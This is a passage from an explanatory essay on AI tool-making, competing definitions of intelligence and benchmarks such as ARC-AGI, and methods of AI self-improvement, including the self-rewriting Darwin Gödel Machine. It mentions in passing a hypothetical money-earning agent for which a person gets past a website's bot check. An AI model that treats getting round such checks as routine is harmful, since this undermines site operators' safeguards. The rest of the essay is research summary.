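*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent would benefit from making its own tools while it fixed bugs in real software. The agent began with only standard terminal commands. One of these replaces text in a file but gives no warning when the text isn't there, so a failed edit can go unnoticed. The agent wrote an editing program that prints a warning in that case. It also wrote a program that displays a library catalogue's specially formatted records in readable form.

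On 500 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% with the basic commands alone and 75.4% when it could also make tools. In a smaller test of 50 problems, the agent solved 31 without tools of its own, 32 when the opening instructions explained how to make them, and 38 when a message after every step also asked it to consider making one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the agent was much better at making useful tools than at noticing that it needed them. The children who failed with the pipe cleaner had a similar problem, though the demonstration gave them more help than the reminder gave the agent, since the reminder didn't describe a tool. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, dropped from 44% to 14% with the tool-making instructions because it often got stuck in a loop.

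Live-SWE-agent discarded its tools at the end of each job. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TEAL, a system that keeps its tools. Its agents answer questions using thousands of poorly labelled data files. Without saved tools, an agent searches the files from scratch for every question.

In TEAL, one agent studies records of earlier attempts and proposes tools to fix what went wrong. Another, the Explorer, looks through the files without seeing any questions and proposes tools an expert would want for working with them. In one run, the system spent about four minutes building a searchable catalogue of all the files, and it revised the search tool 14 times. An agent with the catalogue found the 2018 rate of violent crime in Albany County within four steps, while an agent without it needed nine or ten and usually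 picked the wrong table.

Claude Sonnet 5, limited to 15 steps per question, answered 35.8% of questions in one test correctly without the saved tools and 57.5% with them. In another test, the tools raised its score from 63.2% to 72.5%. When agents had 20 to 30 steps, tools developed with that many steps sometimes lowered the score, while tools developed with fewer steps still helped. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent with plenty of steps can manage without tools, so it is harder to tell which tools are useful.

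The researchers designed the agents' roles and the rules for keeping a tool, but nobody told the system which answers were correct. To test a new tool, the system had an agent repeat a question. It kept the tool only if the agent used it, took few or no extra steps, and reached an answer that was at least as well supported as before. A rival system that kept every tool that ran without an error scored ten points below an agent with no saved tools. It had kept a file-searching program after one success, and 121 of the 126 later calls to that program timed out.

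Making a reliable tool from a general description is also harder than fixing one fault. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to design and program whole sets of tools, then had another model use them on realistic tasks. Tools by GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, scored 0.372 out of 1 for success on those tasks when it had to write everything in one go, and 0.604 when it could run and repair its programs in up to ten steps. Even then, only about a quarter of its tools passed the strictest tests, which included invalid and extreme inputs. The higher score is the fairer measure of a whole system, since human programmers also run their code before they rely on it. The lower score is closer to what the model can do on its own.

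### A compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can carry out, so it is a tool for making other tools. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic (February 2026), describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. The 100,000-line compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

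Carlini did not write the compiler, but he chose the goal, specified parts of the design and wrote the program that kept the agents running. He spent most of his effort on tests that the agents used to check their progress. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, he had an existing compiler, GCC, compile most of the files and left only some to the new one, so that each agent could look for different faults. Each agent picked its own next task and left progress notes for the others.

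The new compiler still needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without full success. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes testing for such breakage in agents' tool libraries by returning to an earlier task after the library has changed.

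The agents had no internet access, but people have published the code of several C compilers, and Claude had very probably trained on some of it. So this is good evidence that AI systems can make a large, complicated tool, but not that they can invent one. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

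The compiler also differs in purpose from Live-SWE-agent's editing program. Claude made the compiler because Carlini asked for it, as a blacksmith makes a hammer for a customer. Live-SWE-agent made its editor to help with its own next step, which is closer to what Betty did.

### Tools for robots

AI models have also designed tools for physical tasks, which may matter to a critic who feels that a program isn't a real tool because it doesn't have to work in the physical world. *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to design attachments for a robot arm. The attachments were for 12 tasks that the arm's ordinary gripper could rarely do, such as gathering loose balls or knocking a cube out of a confined space. The model described each tool's shape in code and planned how the arm should move it. A simulator scored the designs,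 and the model altered or combined the best ones for the next round. For gathering balls, it began with an open scoop and later added guards to stop the balls from bouncing out.

The model's tools scored 24.3% better on average than ordinary human-made tools on four of the tasks. But the ordinary tools, such as a spatula for collecting balls, had not been designed to get the highest score. The model's own designs also beat tools it made from people's written descriptions, though only three people took part, each had five minutes to write, and the resulting tools went through no further rounds of improvement. The researchers supplied the tasks and the scoring rules, and everything took place in simulation.

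*Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (2026) describes a system that builds tools out of basic parts, adjusting the structure, the shape and the robot's movements together. The system evaluated only a small fraction of up to 56 million possible structures. The researchers 3D printed the resulting tools, and a real robot completed all four tasks using movements the system had worked out in simulation. The system had no template for the structure, so its designs depended less on known tools than the C compiler did. A search through combinations can produce a useful structure that nobody specified, though it may not look much like insight.

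Robots can also save software tools. *DexAgent* (2026) describes a system that stores its skills as Python programs, along with programs that check whether a skill has worked. When it improves a skill, it edits a copy and leaves the original unchanged.

### Who sets the goal

In all these cases, people set the overall goal and supplied the programming language or the basic parts. They deserve some of the credit, and a fair report should say what they contributed. Critics can object that these people are the real toolmakers, but human toolmakers also inherit most of what they use. A programmer seldom invents the language she writes in, and a carpenter who makes a guide for his saw did not invent the saw or the idea of a guide. Some crows may also inherit techniques. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, captive adults that already used sticks did not make the more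 complicated stepped tools when given the right leaves, and young birds that learn to make them have at least one parent that uses them.

The animal and child experiments also count against the objection. The experimenters set the task of getting the bucket out of the tube and provided the wire or pipe cleaner, but a child who succeeded still got the credit for inventing the hook. The studies tested whether the subject worked out for itself that bending would help. By that standard, Live-SWE-agent gets some credit for its editor, because its instructions did not tell it to write one that warns about missing text. It gets less credit for deciding to make tools, because its instructions told it to consider that.

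AI systems already decide some of what they need to reach a goal that people have set. An agent that is fixing a fault may decide that it needs a way to read an unusual file, and TEAL's Explorer has to anticipate what later questions will require. Without such a goal, a system would have to notice a problem that nobody had pointed out and judge that it was worth solving. Doing this would be evidence of a further ability, because finding a good problem can be harder than solving it. It would also be harder to attribute the system's success to what people had prepared.

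Creating a tool does not depend on the maker's motive. An engineer who designs a wheelchair for someone else because her employer told her to has still created a tool. This example counts against an objection that a critic may raise, that only a creature with needs of its own, such as a hungry chimpanzee fishing for termites, really creates tools, and that no AI system here had a need like hunger.

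## What counts as intelligence

Premise (3), that intelligence requires thinking, remembering and creating tools, is part of a definition. Critics can define the word as they like, but their conclusion is only interesting if the definition fits what people want to know when they ask whether a machine is intelligent. Experts don't agree on what that is. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that when two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define intelligence in 1986, they all gave somewhat different answers. The definitions below set very different requirements, and the same system can count as intelligent under one and not under another.

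### Success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on dozens of existing definitions to produce their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They define an environment as anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and a player wins a dollar for each correct guess at the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

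They turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would collect in that environment on average.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

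Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the most complicated environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.03, while an agent that earned 0.6 in all three would score about 0.24. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rank it below a crude program that records which actions have tended to bring rewards.

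The weights reflect the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Memory and planning can raise an agent's score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so it does better if it keeps a record of its last action. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for nothing and collect sixteen times as much on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. But the definition doesn't mention memory or planning, so they count only because of the rewards they bring.

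Nobody can calculate Υ for a chatbot, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, but even 10 extra bits would reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter also don't know how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

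### Learning efficiently

Chollet, then at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a program skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also imagines a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would hardly generalise.

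He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. He measures the last of these as follows:

generalisation difficulty = H(solution | practice solution) / H(solution)

Here H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. H(solution | practice solution) is the length of what someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that was perfect on the practice examples. If the full solution takes 1,000 bits and 300 of them still have to be written, the difficulty is 0.3.

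Leaving out some weights, a system that reaches the required skill gets credit of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where both quantities in the bottom line count only information relevant to the task. With a difficulty of 0.3, a system with prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2 gets 1. One that needed 0.5 and 0.7 to reach the same skill gets 0.25.

On this account, a chess program that can't learn isn't intelligent, however well it plays. The intelligence was in the engineers who wrote it, and Chollet says the program has no more of it than the ink and paper of a written proof. He treats a trained network similarly, as a "skill program" that a learning system has produced. This description fits a single-game network better than a current language model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window. The model's parameters stay fixed,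 but the system acquires a skill it didn't show before.

The definition has awkward results for people too. An elderly judge may learn new skills slowly and still analyse a difficult case better than any of her colleagues, and most of us would call her intelligent because of what she can do now. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet wanted a definition that would help researchers build more flexible systems, and he doesn't claim that his is the only correct one.

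He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He argues that human intelligence is general only over the kinds of problems people deal with, and that researchers should measure machines on those problems.

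### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a leading psychological theory, they divide human cognition into ten abilities and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the maximum of 10, but both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories.

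So a system can score well on this list without being able to store new memories, though it can't reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that long context windows and searches of outside documents can hide this gap. They treat these as workarounds, but a definition based only on results would count them toward intelligence.

Tests designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. Legg and Hutter point out that an ordinary IQ test assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a person, but a machine could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. A list of ten abilities makes such specialisation harder but doesn't rule it out.

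The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that intelligence is a single thing that these tests could measure. She argues that there are several kinds, and that being good at one can make a creature worse at another. Young children are good at exploring, or trying things out to learn how the world works, while adults are better at using what they already know to get what they want. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Gopnik and three co-authors compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. If this is right, asking whether a model is more intelligent than a four-year-old is a little like asking whether a library is. The comparison is weaker for an AI agent that runs its own experiments, which a library cannot do.

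### The inner process, and solving something at once

All these definitions except Gopnik's can, at least in principle, be used to score a system without looking inside it. Block used his conversation machine, which finds every reply in a list, to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent gets its results. If a gigantic table let a machine succeed in a huge range of environments, they would call the machine intelligent.

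The two sides use the word "intelligence" for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to let a system run a power station mainly needs to know how it will behave, which Legg and Hutter's definition covers. Someone asking whether the system worked out the answer, or deserves credit for it, needs to know how it produced the answer, which is Block's question. Critics who say that AI "only computes" are asking the second sort of question, so they should accept that neither good nor poor results settle it.

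Landgrebe and Smith favour the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, under which a living creature behaves intelligently when it responds sensibly to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. The response must come suddenly, without trial and error, and must not depend on how many attempts the creature has made before. Their example is a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem at the first attempt.

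Scheler's definition describes something impressive, but it excludes too much. A chemist who tests twenty catalysts before finding one that works is using her intelligence, partly in choosing which twenty to test. An agent that writes a program, reads the error message and corrects the program also works by trial and error. A bare language model that immediately answers a new question comes closer to what Scheler describes, apart from not being alive. Landgrebe and Smith deny that any question it can answer is really new to it. They would then have to explain how GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test, although it worked on those for hours and with software that checked its attempts.

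### Seven cases

The table applies these definitions to cases from earlier sections. Most entries are inferences from a definition, not judgments its supporters have published.

| Case | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | *A Definition of AGI* | Block | Scheler | Gopnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Very low | None | Almost zero | No | No | None |
| Lookup-table machine | High, if the table covers enough environments | None | High on written tests | No | No, nothing is new to it | Passes on what people knew |
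| H.M. | Reduced by memory loss | Reduced by memory loss | High, except for storing memories | Yes | Yes | Some kinds intact |
| Tool-using crow | Some | Some | Almost zero | Probably | If the solution was new | Its own kind |
| Young child | Some | High | Low | Yes | Sometimes | Strong at exploring |
| Bare language model | Unmeasured | Low, learns only within its context | 57% for GPT-5 | Open | Disputed | Passes on what people knew |
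| Agent with stored notes | Probably higher than the bare model | Higher, if notes improve later work | Little higher, notes are a workaround | Open | Not when it uses trial and error | Adds some exploring |

The definitions all give the same result for the calculator but differ most on the lookup-table machine, which is highly intelligent by one standard and has no intelligence by three others. The crow and the child show a problem with using an educated adult as the measure. Most of the tests in *A Definition of AGI* need language or schooling, so a crow would score almost nothing. That is reasonable for a definition of *human-level* intelligence, but it doesn't mean crows have no intelligence.

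None of the six requires all three abilities in premise (3). Block comes closest to requiring thinking, since he wants the right kind of processing, but he doesn't say that this processing must be conscious or proceed in steps. Scheler's sudden solution may involve no steps that the creature could report. Chollet's definition requires learning, and so some way of retaining what is learned, but on his account damage to memory lowers intelligence without abolishing it. That fits the case of Henry Molaison, whose IQ stayed above average after his operation.

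By these definitions, making tools is evidence of intelligence. It is good evidence when the problem is new and the maker had no ready method, because the tool then shows learning or insight, which are central to the definitions. Chollet warns that people attribute intelligence more readily to creatures whose behaviour resembles ours, such as those that use tools or language, than to an octopus that changes its camouflage. A toolmaking requirement may partly reflect this bias.

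Ma and Narayanan (2026) give a definition closer to premise (3) in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. By learning they mean changing one's internal or external state because of what happened before, which includes making new tools and skills. So they require something like memory, but they don't conclude that AI can't be intelligent. They describe a language model that works on the internet, saves files as its memory and writes code to make its own tools. A person gives it a goal, such as earning a certain amount of money by a deadline, and otherwise does only what the agent asks, such as getting past a website's bot check. The agent compares what each method earns and does more of what works.

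Ma and Narayanan argue that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could do arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the person helping it can. With that condition, they assume much of what a critic would dispute. But their example shows that someone can accept a demanding definition of intelligence, one that includes memory and tools, and still think software could meet it. They add that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent, because caring and setting one's own goals are features of human intelligence in particular.

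### ARC-AGI

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, Chollet used only ideas that he thinks people are born with or acquire very early, about physical objects, creatures with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. No puzzle needs language or facts learned at school.

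In 2019 François Chollet thought deep-learning systems were much like a program that finds the most similar situation on record and copies the move for it, though he allowed that later systems might generalise better. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the ARC puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying actions, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at release scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

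On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and manages the record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The harness for the higher score used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context window. Changing the software raised the score by 37 points, and much of that change concerned how much of its earlier moves the model could still access.

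The higher score shouldn't be dismissed just because the harness helped, since people use the whole system. But that score reflects Astra together with OpenAI's software, so the 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other models.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that its score leaves almost no room for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet's own definition gives good reason for caution, because the score reflects how efficiently a system learns during a game but not how much relevant training it had beforehand. He had warned that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data. People also come to the games with experience, many of them from years of playing video games, and nobody has a good way to compare the two kinds of preparation.

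Even so, the games were hard for AI in March, and a system that could only repeat stored moves would do badly in a game it had never seen. The rise is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems can't adapt to anything new. It doesn't show that they can adapt to every new situation, since real situations are rarely as well defined as a small game with a definite way to win.

### Moving the goalposts

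Defenders of AI often complain that critics stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who responded to each success, from playing good checkers to solving simple problems, with "that's not thinking". Chollet quotes her and a writer called Reed, who complained, "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

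Chollet answers that Reed, not the machine, would deserve the praise. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that also work on other problems. A programmer can give a machine the skill without those abilities. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess requires of people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue later won mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which showed that chess was a poor test of intelligence in machines.

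Critics are right that success at a human test proves little about a machine, but by the same reasoning they can't treat every silly mistake as proof that it has no intelligence. If an adult could write a mathematical proof but couldn't count the letters in a word, we would suspect that something was seriously wrong. A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so the same mistake is much weaker evidence about its ability to write proofs.

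It is reasonable to drop a test if there is some reason to think it was poor besides a machine having passed it. The new standard should also apply to people and animals. Chollet said in advance what the ARC series of tests was for. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when no one can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On that view, each new version is another attempt to find such tasks, so releasing one after models have improved on an older version does not necessarily move the goalposts. If all the attempts failed, he would have to give up his doubts.

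His standard is for general intelligence at the human level. A critic can't use it to show that a machine has no intelligence at all, because crows have some intelligence and would also fail it.

### Capability and intelligence

Some critics accept that language models can do a great deal but deny that they are intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call a calculator capable but not intelligent, because it contains several efficient methods for arithmetic but can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but can explain many things with a few ideas. Physicists, for instance, use the same inverse square law, in which a quantity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, to describe gravity, electric force and sound. Krakauer and colleagues summarise intelligence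 as "less is more", and suspect that language models instead do more by using more resources.

They support this with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between symbols by trial and error, and their brain activity came to reflect which set applied. When researchers explained the task to people in words, the same pattern appeared within minutes. According to Krakauer and colleagues, nobody had yet shown that an instruction could do this to a language model. Gurnee and colleagues' later citrus-fruit experiment came somewhat closer, since an instruction changed what went on inside Claude. But steering a model towards a topic is much simpler than giving it an understanding of how a task is organised.

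Krakauer and colleagues also count the energy a system uses when judging its intelligence, but Legg and Hutter have a good argument against that. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would call it equally intelligent and remarkably efficient, not more intelligent because its brain was smaller. This objection doesn't apply to the idea that intelligence means reusing a few general methods, because that idea is about how widely a system can apply what it has learned.

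Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes nearly the opposite view. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he describes intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future, and he thinks the right computation is enough for it. In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of that time were general in the important sense, because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer finished in 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

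The comparison with ENIAC helps separate generality from competence. A system can attempt almost any task and do many of them badly. But ENIAC was general by design, since anyone could see how to program it for a new calculation. A language model's range might come from a few widely applied methods or from a very large number of narrow ones, and its answers alone often don't show which.

The studies of models' inner workings described earlier give evidence for both. The models that Nikankin and colleagues examined did arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, as Krakauer and colleagues would expect. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku reused its component for adding 6 and 9 in text that didn't look like a sum, which is a very small example of doing more with less. Researchers have traced too few cases to say how typical such reuse is.

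## How AI systems improve themselves

None of these definitions requires an intelligent system to improve itself. Self-improvement became part of the debate through a forecast by the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

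Repeated self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points.

In *Bootstrapping in your organization and community*, Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, recalls a 1962 report in which he planned a laboratory to study how computers can help people think. The laboratory would produce knowledge and tools for working better, which it could then use in its next round of research. He called this feedback "bootstrapping". A programmer does the same thing when she uses a text editor to write a better one. Engelbart considered people essential to the process, and said in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002) that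 solutions come from people whose abilities computers extend, not from the computer alone.

Today's self-improving systems fall between the two ideas. Software does much of the work of improvement, but it follows a procedure that people designed.

### Training on checked answers

A model can learn from its own answers if something separates the good ones from the bad. Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a method called STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner":

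1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each of many questions. The researchers already have the right answers.
2. A program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers train the original model on all the reasoning that led to right answers, leaving out the hints. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

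A model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60% when trained on the answers without any reasoning. People had written only a few examples of reasoning to start the process.

The method works because a model that usually fails at a problem may still succeed occasionally. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a certain problem and makes 16 independent attempts. The chance that all 16 fail is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 97%. On average, about three of the 16 will be right. A verifier, which has to be able to check answers but not produce them, picks out the right ones, and training the model on those makes similar answers more likely.

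The calculation assumes a 20% chance of solving that particular problem on each attempt. A model that scores 20% on a whole test might solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Repeated attempts also usually fail when the chance of success is very low. With a 1% chance per attempt, 16 attempts produce a right answer only about 15% of the time, and with a 0.01% chance they almost never do.

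Reinforcement learning with a verifier, the reward training that produced today's reasoning models, follows the same principle but also makes failed attempts less likely. Under the common scheme described earlier, the model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, because every score equals the average, which makes every weight zero. People still supply the problems, along with the right answers in mathematics or the program tests in coding.

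### Self-play

A system that plays against itself doesn't need a supply of problems to train on. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting with only the rules. Its network took in a position, gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had selected and to predict the result of the game more accurately.

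AlphaZero bootstrapped in the full sense, because a better network made its search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The network's design, the training procedure and the rules of the game stayed the same throughout. The rules also served as a perfect verifier, because they determine who has won.

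Most tasks people want a language model to do have no winner, as a game does. Andrew Zhao and colleagues got around this in *Absolute Zero* (2025) by having one model both set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the model has to supply the missing part. If the program multiplies a number by 3 and adds 1, and the output is 22, the missing input is 7. Running the program shows whether an answer is right.

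The model also earns a reward for setting puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in two of eight attempts, the reward for setting that puzzle is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Harder puzzles earn more, but a puzzle the model always solves or never solves earns nothing. This steers the model toward setting puzzles slightly beyond what it can reliably solve. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored about ten points higher on average on standard tests of mathematics and programming.

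The "zero" in the name means that people wrote none of the problems used in this stage of training. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and the researchers chose the types of puzzle and the rewards. AlphaZero, by contrast, began by playing almost at random.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

An AI system can also change the program it runs in. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, such a proof is hardly ever available for a useful change. For example, an extra tool may help an agent that runs on one model but confuse the same agent when it runs on another.

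In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, usually one with a good score and few descendants. That agent studied records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature for itself and wrote the code. If the resulting agent could still edit programs, the system tested it and added it to the archive.

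After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of a sample of real software faults, up from 20% for the original agent. On a different set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

A control experiment tested whether the agents were also getting better at making improvements. The original agent wrote all the changes in this version, and progress soon levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. Because the only difference was that improved agents wrote changes in the full system, this is evidence that they had become better at improving others. Another version always modified the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive. It did worse, because one bad change made later progress harder.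 The ancestry of the best agent on the software faults had included two drops in the score.

Much of the system did not change. The parameters of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen, and the agents could not alter the tests or the rule for picking the next parent. The improvements carried over when the researchers switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the faults and the best one 59.5%. Better models can also make some of this work unnecessary. In the tests of Live-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved 70.6% of the full set of problems with only the basic commands. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored lower, after a run of about two weeks.

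Later systems change some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues left fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by how well all their descendants perform. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, as the two drops in the earlier experiment illustrate. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. However much a system can edit, there must still be a way to determine whether a change is an improvement.

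AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator written by people scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One task was to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers.

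AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's training routines by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. It thus helped produce later versions of the Gemini models it runs on, though DeepMind called such gains moderate and said each cycle takes months. The models' parameters stayed the same while AlphaEvolve was searching, and people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators.

### Model collapse

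Self-training can also make a model worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a study of models trained in sequence, each on text the previous one wrote. They called the resulting decline model collapse.

It follows from the way sampling works. Suppose 1% of a model's sentences mention a rare bird, and its successor trains on only 100 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the bird. In the simplest case, where the successor exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, the bird is then gone for good, because no later model will ever see it. If D is the chance that two sentences picked at random differ, and each generation trains on N sentences from the last, then on average

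new D = (1 − 1/N) × old D

With N = 100, diversity halves in about 69 generations. Real training sets are much larger, and real models don't simply copy frequencies, so diversity may fall much more slowly. But models also make errors, which the next generation learns as if they were facts.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation of the model on text the previous one had produced. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

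Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied how errors grow when each generation's output replaces the earlier training data and when it is added to that data. In a simple case, fitting a straight line to noisy points, replacing the data makes the average error after n generations n times the initial error. If the output is added instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the initial error, because successive generations contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of that error. They found the same contrast when they trained small language models.

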